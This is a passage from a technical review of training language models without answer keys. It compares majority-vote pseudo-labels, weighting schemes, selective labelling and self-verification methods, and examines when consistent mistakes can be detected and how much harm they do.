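Sundaram and colleagues used contest questions that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts 28 percent of the time, so some of the questions were probably within reach. Training on them directly still brought only marginal improvement. After training on the teacher's problems, the student solved about four times as many of the held-out MATH questions with one attempt, and twice as many with 32 attempts. On HARP, another set of contest questions, it solved twice as many with one attempt and 1.5 times as many with 32.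 The starting rates were very low in all these cases.

Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress also worked better than rewarding it for problems of suitable difficulty, and avoided the instability and loss of variety that Sundaram and colleagues found with difficulty rewards. The teacher's problems were useful even when most of its answers were wrong. How well a question was posed and how difficult it was mattered more than whether its answer was correct. This weakens the argument that unreliable labels make problems useless when the model is divided on them, although SOAR rejects sets of problems that don't improve the student, a check that ordinary majority voting lacks.

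SOAR requires a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reimplementation that trains the student four times on each of four problem sets, with ten updates each time, for a total of 160 student updates per teacher update.

It also needs true answers to the hard problems to measure whether the student is solving more of them. The teacher's own problems need no checked answers, so the answer key can be much smaller than the training set. But majority answers can't replace the key, because agreement can rise without the student getting more problems right.

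## The case for keeping every problem and changing how the model learns from it

A filter either keeps a problem or drops it. The alternative is to train on every problem but give the doubtful ones less weight. Suppose a majority answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, and training on a wrong answer does as much harm as training on a right one does good. On average, training on that problem then gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the benefit of training on one whose answer is certain. A filter that drops the problem loses this benefit, while ordinary training gives it the same weight as a problem whose answer is certain. A small weight keeps some of the benefit and adds much less noise than full weight would.

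Weights are also less sensitive to sampling error than cut-offs. A problem near a cut-off may be kept with one sample of candidates and dropped with the next, while a gradual weight would change only slightly. Cut-offs can also discard useful data, such as the good pairs that ConSelf's filter removed, and they need tuning on checked problems.

### Weighting each pair by its winner's support

Zhang and colleagues changed the training loss as well as filtering the problems. Their consensus-driven DPO multiplies the loss for each preference pair by R(y⁺), the consensus score of the preferred program:

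loss = −R(y⁺) · log σ(r̂)

Here r̂ is the quantity inside σ in the standard DPO loss. It is positive when training has moved the model towards the preferred program and away from the rejected one.

For example, two pairs might have winners that score 0.9 and 0.3. At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so r̂ is 0 and both pairs have an unweighted loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. Weighting by the scores reduces the losses to 0.62 and 0.21. Each pair's influence on the model's update is proportional to R(1 − σ(r̂)), which is 0.45 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, so the better-supported pair has three times the influence.

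This advantage fades as the model learns the first pair. Once σ(r̂) reaches 0.83 for that pair, its push has fallen to 0.9 × 0.17, or about 0.15, the same as the second pair's if the model has not yet learned that one. A low weight slows learning from a doubtful pair but doesn't prevent it, so a wrong pair still pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Many doubtful pairs can also outweigh a few good ones. On DeepSeek-Coder, the filter kept 6,372 pairs and dropped about 40,400. If the winners averaged 0.9 in the kept pairs and 0.3 in the dropped ones, the dropped pairs would have had about twice the total weight of the kept pairs.

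The weight also doesn't depend on the loser's score. In the earlier count_primes example, the correct program scores 0.85, and ConSelf pairs it with losers that score 0.75 and 0.08. Both kinds of pair get a weight of 0.85, although the second reflects a much clearer preference. ScPO weights pairs by the gap in votes, so it would give them different weights.

### Reweighting pairs within a problem

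*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO, or PC-Dr.DPO. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the same questions that will later measure its accuracy, without seeing the answers. PC-Dr.DPO samples 32 candidates for each question and forms eight preference pairs. Let νᵢ be the value of σ for pair i in the DPO loss, so that νᵢ is high when the model already ranks the pair as intended. The pair's weight within its problem is

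wᵢ = νᵢ^(1/b) / Σₖ νₖ^(1/b)

where b is twice the vote share. When the vote is divided, b is small, and the weight shifts towards pairs that the model already ranks as intended. Those pairs produce smaller updates, so problems with divided votes should change the model less.

For example, if a problem has two pairs with ν of 0.6 and 0.4, their weights are 0.56 and 0.44 at a vote share of 90 percent, and 0.69 and 0.31 at a vote share of 25 percent. The upper bound on the size of the update is proportional to the sum of wᵢ(1 − νᵢ), which falls from 0.49 to 0.46, or only about 6 percent. If the loss were multiplied by the vote share instead, the same drop in vote share would cut the update by 72 percent.

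The effect is even smaller at the start of each round. PC-Dr.DPO uses the model that wrote the current candidates as its reference model, so ν starts at 0.5 for every pair and all the weights are equal, whatever the vote share. The weights differ only after training moves the model away from that reference.

Two other parts of the method may matter as much. The first is how it chooses the winning answer. After the first round, it adds up how much the latest round of training raised the log-probability of each answer's solutions, and picks the answer with the highest total. The second is a cache, which stores the candidate solutions to a problem when they all agree. If a later majority contradicts the stored answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. This keeps later majorities from overwriting unanimous answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

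The researchers tested the first two parts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The full method scored 45.8 percent on 83 questions from AMC, another American mathematics contest, and 73.3 percent on 500 MATH questions. The scores were 42.0 and 72.3 with the same b for every problem, and 44.6 and 71.4 with ordinary vote counting. Using the same b lowered the AMC score by 3.8 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, and with so few questions the run would be worth repeating. In a separate test on a Llama model, removing the cache lowered accuracy on MATH from 58.4 to 56.3 percent.

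Across five models and six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 settings. It won 18, tied four and lost six, and every method collapsed in the other two, which the paper counts as matches. Half of the 18 wins were by 1.1 percentage points or less, and the losses ranged from 1.1 to 4.1 points. The three largest wins, of 10.0, 18.3 and 34.4 points, were on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. There, the other methods left the model worse than before training, while PC-Dr.DPO improved it. The comparison uses each model's accuracy at the end of training, so it favors methods that avoid a late decline. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that the whole method makes training more stable than to the claim that the weights themselves help.

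### Weighting by a judge's confidence

Vote share is not the only possible basis for a weight. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, use the model's confidence in its own assessments. In their method, COSE, one model writes questions, checks whether they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. The weight of each answer in training is

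v · c_V · c_J, with a minimum of 0.1

where v is the validity score for the question, c_V is the model's confidence in that score, and c_J is its confidence in its judgement of the answer. The minimum keeps doubtful answers in training.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with two questions. The first asks for the speed of a train that travels 60 km in 45 minutes. The model correctly answers 80 km/h, and the weight is 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94, or 0.67. The second asks how long a 240-litre tank takes to fill at 12 litres a minute while it leaks 4 litres a minute. The model answers 20 minutes instead of 30, and the judge gives it a score of 0.55. But the product of the three factors is 0.098, so the weight is 0.10, and the mistake has about a seventh as much influence as the correct answer.

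However, the confidence formula is unlikely to produce a value as low as the 0.31 that the judge has in the second example. For each token the judge writes, confidence is

1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy over possible next tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. COSE then averages this over the whole judgement. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that is exactly undecided between "correct" and "incorrect" still has a confidence of 0.94 at that token. To average 0.31, it would have to be as uncertain at every token as if it were choosing among about 3,700 equally likely ones, which would hardly produce readable text. In practice, most of the variation in the weights probably comes from the validity score.

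COSE's results are also hard to interpret. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it raised average accuracy on ten general reasoning benchmarks from 54.6 to 62.5 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for the best of three other self-training methods. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average rose from 46.6 to 86.5 percent, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.0 to 82.7 percent. A model that small could hardly learn so much science from questions it wrote itself, so leaked test questions or a scoring error seem more likely.

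Removing the weights lowered average accuracy in mathematics from 79.6 to 69.3 percent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 81.4 to 68.9 percent on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Wei and colleagues ran this test only on these two models, and the Llama model's gain with the weights, from 48.0 percent before training to 81.4 percent after, is implausibly large.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Weighting by agreement or confidence gives a high weight to mistakes that most candidates share. If 14 of 15 programs count 1 as a prime and the other is correct, the faulty programs have a consensus score of 0.93. ConSelf would give a pair that prefers one of these faulty programs more weight than the pair in the earlier example, whose correct winner scored 0.85. PC-Dr.DPO addresses only errors that come from sampling too few candidates, not wrong majorities that persist with more samples. Wei and colleagues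 acknowledge that COSE can keep reinforcing errors when the judge is confident.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to answer this objection directly by changing how the model chooses its pseudo-label. They assume that a correct answer is more likely to survive when the model can't rely on its favourite way of solving the problem. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 16 solutions from the current model, which they call the anchor.
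2. Make a temporary copy and train it for one step to make the anchor's most probable tokens less likely. This copy is the explorer.
3. Sample 16 solutions from the explorer.
4. Choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, 2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₀ is its share among the anchor's solutions and p₁ its share among the explorer's.

Suppose a wrong answer has 50 percent of the anchor's votes but 10 percent of the explorer's, while the right answer has 30 and 25 percent. The harmonic means are 0.17 and 0.27, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label. Pooling the votes would choose the wrong answer, by 30 percent to 27.5 percent.

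Solutions that give the new pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and those that give the anchor's old majority answer get 0.5. If the update uses only the anchor's solutions, the average reward in this example is 0.55. Before GRPO rescales them, the advantages are +0.45 for the right answer, −0.05 for the old majority answer, and −0.55 for all other answers. The half reward therefore limits the damage if the method has replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. The update includes the explorer's solutions only when the anchor's recent vote shares average more than 50 percent.

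In an ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method averaged 56.3 percent accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 56.0 percent when the anchor's majority answer served as the pseudo-label. Always training on the explorer's solutions lowered accuracy to 53.4 percent. The new way of choosing labels thus added little to the final score, and controlling when to use the explorer's solutions mattered more. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the anchor and the explorer agree on a wrong answer. The size of the temporary training step also has to be tuned to the model.

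Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, keep the majority answer as the label but look for evidence that the votes don't contain. They use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. SpeCal averages these over each solution, so that every solution becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. It then measures how far apart a problem's eight solutions are and in how many independent directions they differ. The problem's weight is

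m · exp(−(η − 0.45)² / (2 · 0.25²))

where m is the overall spread and η is the effective number of directions divided by seven, the most that eight points can have. The weight is highest when the solutions are well spread out along about three directions. For the same spread, a problem whose solutions differ equally in all seven directions gets 9 percent of the maximum weight, and one whose solutions differ in a single direction gets 47 percent.

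SpeCal also weights each solution by how well the main differences among the other seven account for its position. It then multiplies the solution's advantage by both weights, after some rescaling. Two problems with the same vote can therefore affect the model differently. If seven of eight solutions reach a wrong answer by nearly identical reasoning, the spread may be small and the weight low. But the same would happen if their shared answer were right, so SpeCal is at most a partial answer to the objection.

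The next table compares both methods with ordinary majority voting and with training on true answers. The scores are accuracies averaged over eight benchmarks for Dual Consensus and six for SpeCal, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Method and model | Before training | Majority voting | New method | True answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual Consensus, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
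| Dual Consensus, Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Dual Consensus, Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| SpeCal, Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.5 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| SpeCal, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.7 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 51.1 |

Dual Consensus made the largest difference on the Llama model, where majority voting had barely helped. Its lead over the best alternative, another label-free method that scored 30.6, was only 0.8 points. SpeCal's gains of 2.9 and 2.4 points are more consistent, and each score averages three training runs. Tang and colleagues used the same settings for both models. When they varied those settings on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average stayed between 44.1 and 45.6 percent, always above majority voting. This supports the claim that weights can need less tuning than a cut-off.

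### Fixed labels and early stopping

Shafayat and colleagues tested two ways of stabilizing SRT that don't estimate how reliable each problem is. In the first, the original model's majority answer to each question serves as the pseudo-label throughout training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this made training much more stable and gave accuracy comparable to SRT's.

Fixed labels remove the incentive behind SRT's collapse, because a model that answers 1 to every question gets a reward only where the stored answer is 1. They also can't become less accurate during training, as the labels in Wang, Lu and colleagues' experiments did. But they can't improve either, so if the original model's majority answer was wrong, training keeps rewarding it even after the model has learned to solve the problem.

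The second stabilizer is early stopping. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and used the model's accuracy on them to decide when to stop training. This requires true answers to those problems, so it can't be used when there is no answer key at all. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point in training on all the test sets, so stopping when accuracy on the 174 problems peaked also gave nearly the best result on the others. With one attempt per problem and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error on 174 problems is about 3.8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to choose reliably between two versions of the model that differ by a point or two.

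## Whether consistent mistakes can be found without outside checks

Filters and weights based on agreement go wrong when most of a model's candidate answers share a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether a model could find such mistakes by itself and how much harm they do if it can't.

### Two reasons a majority vote can be wrong

A vote can pick the wrong answer because the model favours that answer, or because the model favours the right one and an unlucky sample went the other way. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these two causes for problems with only two possible answers and an odd number m of independent candidates. Let p be the pass rate, and define:

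- B is 1 if the model favours the wrong answer (p < ½) and 0 if it favours the right one (p > ½).
- V is the chance that the majority in a sample differs from the answer the model favours.
- U is the chance that the pseudo-label is wrong.

Then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the model favours the right answer, U = V, so only bad luck can produce a wrong pseudo-label. If it favours the wrong answer, U = 1 − V, so only luck can produce a right one. The paper also bounds V:

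V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

With 15 candidates and a pass rate of 60 percent, the vote is wrong when seven or fewer candidates are right, which happens about 21 percent of the time. With a pass rate of 40 percent, V is the same but B is 1, so the vote is wrong about 79 percent of the time.

| Candidates | Vote wrong at a 60% pass rate | Vote wrong at a 40% pass rate | Upper bound on V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
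| 15 | 21% | 79% | 74% |
| 51 | 7% | 93% | 36% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 13% |

The bound is loose when m is small, but it shows that chance errors shrink exponentially as m grows. Sampling more answers helps only when the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. If its most common answer is wrong on 30 percent of problems, the share of wrong pseudo-labels approaches 30 percent as m grows.

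The paper extends this to training by bounding the true error of a model trained on majority-vote preference pairs. More pairs and more candidates shrink the sampling terms in the bound, but not the share of problems on which the model favours the wrong answer. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true error may be lower.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer.

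### Why the votes can't show which case holds

Swapping the right and wrong answers doesn't change the vote share, as the four count_primes cases showed, or the probability of the votes. Suppose nine of 15 candidates return 4 and six return 5. The probability of that split is 20.7 percent if 4 is right and the pass rate is 60 percent, and also if 5 is right and the pass rate is 40 percent. The two probabilities are equal for every other split too.

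By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations does not change their relative odds. If majorities of this size are right 80 percent of the time on similar problems, the best estimate that this one is right is also 80 percent, but someone has to check the answers to some similar problems to learn that figure.

This argument applies to votes, but a model also produces other signals, such as its internal states or its judgement of its own work. These might differ between right and wrong answers even when the votes look the same. Showing that a signal tracks correctness and not just confidence requires comparing it with true answers at some point; otherwise, the link is an assumption. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* concludes that a wrong majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

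### The case for outside checks

Yu and colleagues found that a correct answer is often among the candidates but loses the vote. *TRUER* (2026) found the same pattern, with 32 candidates per problem, in models that had already been trained with majority voting. In these cases, a check that could recognize the correct answer would find it among the candidates.

*TRUER* also audited the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 500 MATH questions. The rewards were about 94 percent accurate at the end, slightly less accurate than at the start, and 82 percent of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a wrong majority always has at least as many candidates as the right answer it beats. But at 82 percent, between four and five wrong candidates were rewarded for each correct one that missed its reward. So the typical wrong majority was probably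 not a close vote that a larger sample would reverse.

Overall reward accuracy can also make the labels look better than they are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a case in which only 37 percent of majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92 percent of rewards were. When candidates give many different answers, most are wrong and differ from the majority answer, so they correctly get a reward of 0. If three of 15 candidates share a wrong answer, one is right and 11 are wrong in other ways, then 11 of the 15 rewards are correct, but all three candidates that get a 1 are wrong.

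Polling other models may not help much either, because different models can share a misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Errors in mathematics or code may be less uniform than these errors in legal knowledge.

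An outside check can help even if it is often wrong, as long as its errors differ from the model's. *Checking the Checkers* describes a tool-based verifier that was right about only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it approved. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.

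### Choosing which problems to have labelled

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much it would help to find the wrong majority answers. Masking the wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable in the Qwen3 experiment described earlier, and they found the same pattern with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and on logic puzzles. On most models, a closely related version that shrinks the advantages on wrongly labelled problems almost to zero did about as well as training with all the true answers. Knowing which majority answers are wrong may therefore help nearly as much as knowing the right answers.

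Since masking requires the answer key, they looked for a way to spend a limited number of labels. Their measure of a label's value, the corrective advantage gap (CAG), is the distance between two lists of advantages for a problem's candidates:

CAG = ‖A − Ã‖

Here A is the advantage computed with the true answer, and Ã is the advantage computed with the majority answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model is given the wins and losses of four players, except for one player's losses, and has to find the missing number. Total wins must equal total losses, so the answer is 6. Of the model's eight candidates, two give 3, which becomes the pseudo-label after a tie, and one gives 6. With the pseudo-label, the two candidates that gave 3 each get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct one gets −0.58. With the true answer, the correct one gets +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. The CAG is 4.41.

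The same formula gives these values for other sets of eight candidates:

| Candidates | CAG |
| --- | --- |
| The majority answer is right | 0 |
| All eight share a wrong answer | 0 |
| Five share a wrong answer, three are wrong in other ways | 2.83 |
| Five share a wrong answer, three are right | 5.66 |

A label is most useful when it would reverse the update, and useless when every candidate gives the same wrong answer, because the candidates all get the same reward with or without the true answer. So the rule would leave the most consistent mistakes uncorrected, although GRPO wouldn't reinforce them either.

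The CAG itself depends on the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it. At each update:

1. A small classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, using the model's hidden states, the lengths of the candidates and how the votes divide.
2. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels it trusts most, for 10 to 25 percent of the mathematics problems depending on the model, and multiplies their advantages by the estimated reliability.
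3. A second classifier predicts the CAG for the remaining problems, and CARE requests true answers for those with the highest predictions, up to 20 percent of the batch.
4. The model trains on these two groups, and CARE drops the rest.
5. The new labels also train the two classifiers.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on DAPO. The two middle columns are for simpler methods that use the same 20 percent budget and take majority answers for the other problems.

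| Model | Before training | Majority voting | Random labels | Labels where votes are most divided | CARE | All true answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

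CARE closed between 55 and 100 percent of the gap between majority voting and true answers. Random labels barely changed the results, and choosing the most divided problems was no better. The difference between CARE and majority voting was larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority voting lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on these from 12.4 to 9.4 percent, while CARE raised it to 91.0 percent and true answers raised it to 92.7 percent.

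Some of CARE's lead comes from dropping most of the doubtful pseudo-labels, which the simpler rules keep. When Wang and colleagues trained on the labelled problems alone, the simpler rules consistently improved. However, replacing CARE's second classifier with a random choice made its results worse, so choosing the right problems to label also seems to matter.

The budget is also larger than it may sound, because it applies to every batch and training passes through the data twice. If CARE chose different problems on each pass, it would receive true answers to up to 40 percent of all the training problems.

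### Combining labels with pseudo-labels

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common software framework for deciding which problems to drop, which to label and which to train on without labels. PivotTrace, one of the selection methods it supports, estimates uncertainty from shifts in the model's attention as it writes a solution. The method requests labels for a small sample of problems across the whole range of uncertainty, then uses their pass rates to set thresholds. It discards the problems the model seems to have mastered, trains on the middle group with pseudo-labels, and requests labels for the most uncertain group. ConSelf's filter drops problems at both ends of the range, including the most uncertain ones that PivotTrace would send for labelling.

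In a test with Qwen3-4B-Base, the method discarded 42.1 percent of the problems, requested labels for 29.3 percent, and used pseudo-labels for the remaining 28.6 percent. Average accuracy was 49.5 percent on mathematics and 64.9 percent on general reasoning, which is 0.3 and 0.6 points higher than training on the full set with all the true answers. Leads that small could be chance, but matching full supervision with under a third of the labels is still useful. The method would discard confident mistakes, so they would do no harm but would never be corrected.

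*DE-Venus* also includes a method called GeoMin, which uses a few labels to look for majority answers that are wrong. From labelled problems, it learns how the model's hidden states differ between right and wrong candidates, which votes alone can't show. On an unlabelled problem, it checks whether the majority candidates resemble the right ones and the minority candidates the wrong ones, and filters out pseudo-labels that fail this test. With GeoMin and true answers for 10 percent of the problems, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 47.9 percent in mathematics, compared with 46.7 percent with all the true answers and 42.7 percent with majority voting and no labels.

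Skipping this step lowered performance in a test on loan applications. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict credit limits from 500 labelled cases, then added 1,000 unlabelled ones. With the score from labelled cases alone set to 100, adding the unlabelled cases with majority-vote pseudo-labels lowered it to 97, while using GeoMin raised it to 114. They measured success only with the company's own metric, and the underlying scores are not public.

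### Asking the model to check its own work

A model might not need labels if it can check answers more reliably than it can produce them. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, making 47 from the numbers 2, 5 and 9 requires a search, but checking the answer 5 × 9 + 2 takes only two operations.

He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote solutions, then judged them right or wrong in response to a separate prompt, and its verdict served as the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy on separate puzzles than when trained with a reward for confidence. The accuracy of the verdicts fell around 200 updates, as training favoured solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, but then recovered and stayed above 50 percent. The share of solutions that were truly correct kept rising.

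Whether the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned depended on the judge's instructions. It learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 percent to above 80 percent.

Countdown is an unusually favourable case, though. A few lines of code could check every solution perfectly, so a language model isn't needed. With count_primes, checking an output takes about as much work as computing it. Many contest questions are also hard to check, because you can't tell from the final number whether it is right.

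Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested self-checking on harder material: mathematics, science and programming questions without their answers. For each question, the model writes eight solutions and puts each through three checks:

1. It works out from the solution what the question must have been, then compares this with the actual question.
2. It looks for errors of fact and logic.
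3. It judges whether the answer is correct.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution has to pass every time to be accepted. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the accepted solutions. Checking all eight solutions to one question can take 160 calls to the model. For each subject, the table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
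| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

(The 16.7-point gain the abstract reports for the middle model in mathematics is the sum over two contests.) Filtering clearly mattered for code, where training Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions made it worse than before. The form of the check mattered too, since in mathematics simply asking whether each solution was correct, also five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points instead of 8.4.

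Some of the gains may have little to do with finding mistakes. The smallest model's science result includes a rise from 16.7 to 26.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. Lee and Liang also used validation questions with known answers to choose which version of each model to keep.

Repeating a check has the same limit as sampling more candidates. It removes chance errors in judging, but a judge that makes the same systematic error as the solver will approve the mistake all five times. Reconstructing the question is more promising because it could expose solutions that consistently answer a different question from the one asked. It wouldn't expose an error made after reading the question correctly, such as counting 1 as a prime. Lee and Liang acknowledge that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes.

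*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. One model alternates between solving problems and verifying solutions. Majority answers supply the training labels for the verifier, which then filters the pseudo-labels for the solver. Self-verification accuracy rose from about 55 percent to over 85 percent, and the method beat other label-free methods by 4.7 to 5.9 percent on mathematics benchmarks. A verifier trained this way can catch a wrong majority if it learns to recognize bad reasoning from other problems. But if the same mistake produces the majority answer on many problems, the verifier learns to approve it. An average accuracy of 85 percent doesn't show how often the verifier rejects a wrong answer that nearly all the candidates share.

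### Whether wrong majorities do much harm

If unrelated errors cancel within a batch, as Wilson and colleagues found, most wrong majorities may not need finding. To work out how much error remains, they split the majority-vote update into a part along the correct update and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. As batches grow, the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update approaches

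ε · (sₑ / s_g) · √(ρₑ / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of wrong labels, sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct contributions, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how far each kind points in a common direction. If 30 percent of labels are wrong, the sizes are equal and the errors are as well aligned as the correct contributions, misdirection is 30 percent of the correct update. If the errors are 50 times less aligned, it is about 4 percent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured errors roughly 30 to 60 times less aligned, about the same as for random rewards.

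By this account, errors from the belief that 1 is a prime should mostly cancel out because the belief affects few problems, but a habit of stopping loops one step early could affect hundreds of programming problems, and those errors wouldn't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and on problems that training revisits until their errors build up.

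When He and colleagues rewarded a model's confidence on 25 problems, one at a time, training changed whether its preferred answer was right on only three of them. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the candidate answer with the highest reward was usually correct. It usually was on the two problems where the model went from wrong to right, so training strengthened something the model could already do. This suggests that a model rarely corrects a consistent mistake by training on the problem where it makes that mistake.

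It may still correct mistakes elsewhere. He and colleagues next trained the model on six problems, again separately, and this time the highest-reward candidates were mostly wrong. In every case the model went from wrong to right on the same two untrained problems as in the first experiment. But its most confident candidates for those two were already mostly right, so any training that made the model more decisive might have produced the same result.

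In the 32-problem experiment, He and colleagues used majority voting and a harder selection of problems. They sampled 64 candidate answers for each DAPO problem and chose problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40 percent of the votes. At a few early updates, one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels happened to be right, and after 100 updates none were. Accuracy still rose on the 2024 AIME and 2023 AMC questions.

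This shows that training on wrong majorities doesn't have to damage a model, but the wrong labels may not have taught it anything useful. Training can also improve scores by getting a model to finish its solutions and present answers in the expected form. In Chen and colleagues' work, rewarding the format alone produced most of the gain on linear equations. Training separately on the same 32 problems with true answers, random answers and a format reward would help distinguish these explanations.

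The result does not carry over to large sets either. He and colleagues also trained on random samples of DAPO for 600 updates each. Training stayed stable on samples of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on samples of 512 or more. Their explanation is that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing much in general. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Wrong majorities could therefore be harmless in a small set but still cause, in a large one, the collapse that Wang and colleagues prevented by masking them.

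### What would settle the question

An experiment could test whether a model can detect its own consistent mistakes. Researchers would collect problems on which at least 80 percent of the candidate answers agree, then grade the majority answers with a key that the model never sees. They would check whether self-checking, hidden states or any other signal separates right majorities from wrong ones with the same vote share. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the signal adds nothing to the votes. If a signal needs labels for calibration, researchers should test it on a different subject, because labels from the same subject would already provide an outside check on the same kind of mistake.

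Another would measure the harm. Starting from the same model, researchers would train with majority voting on sets of 32, 512 and 17,000 problems, continuing past the point where the full set normally collapses. Each set would need four versions:

- all the pseudo-labels
- the wrong ones masked with the key
- an equal number masked at random
- the same number masked by the best detector from the first experiment

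If random masking prevented collapse as well as masking with the answer key did, wrong majorities would not be the main cause. If masking with the detector worked as well as masking with the key, a model could do without outside checks, at least for that kind of problem. Wang and colleagues' masking experiment covers the first two versions on the full DAPO set, but it has no random control, so it can't separate the effect of removing wrong labels from the effect of training on fewer and easier problems.

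## Whether selecting problems is what produces the gains

It is similarly unclear whether selection causes the gains from methods that choose problems without an answer key. A filter like ConSelf's changes which problems the model trains on, but it also changes the number of problems, the number of updates and the share of labels that are correct. ConSelf also changes the training loss. Any of these changes could explain its gains.

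### Filtering and weighting separately

Zhang and colleagues tested ConSelf's filter and its weights separately. One of their baselines, Self-DPO, has neither, so the results cover all four combinations. The scores are average percentages of problems solved.

| Model | No training | Neither | Weights only | Filter only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.52 | 33.73 | 33.89 | 34.75 | 35.66 |
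| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 61.58 | 60.13 | 61.02 | 62.23 | 63.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.56 | 71.78 | 72.25 | 73.58 | 74.39 |

Removing the filter from the full method lowered the three averages by 4.96, 3.54 and 2.88 percent, while removing the weights lowered them by 2.55, 1.63 and 1.09 percent. Adding the filter gained 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, and adding the weights gained 0.2 to 1.0. The filter alone also beat the weights alone on all five benchmarks for every model, so the weights can't be the main source of the gains. But on CodeLlama, the filter alone scored only 0.23 points above the untrained model.

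For all three models, the weights helped more on the filtered problems than on the full set. If the weights are meant to limit the damage from doubtful pairs, we would expect the opposite, because the full set has many more of those pairs. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Each score averages three runs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. Three runs can be misleading, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *DataFlex-RL*. They compared eight ways of selecting or reweighting candidates in verified training and kept everything else the same. With three runs each, the best of the four selection rules kept the half of the candidates with the largest advantages. With 12 runs, that rule scored below ordinary training, and none of the eight methods was clearly better.

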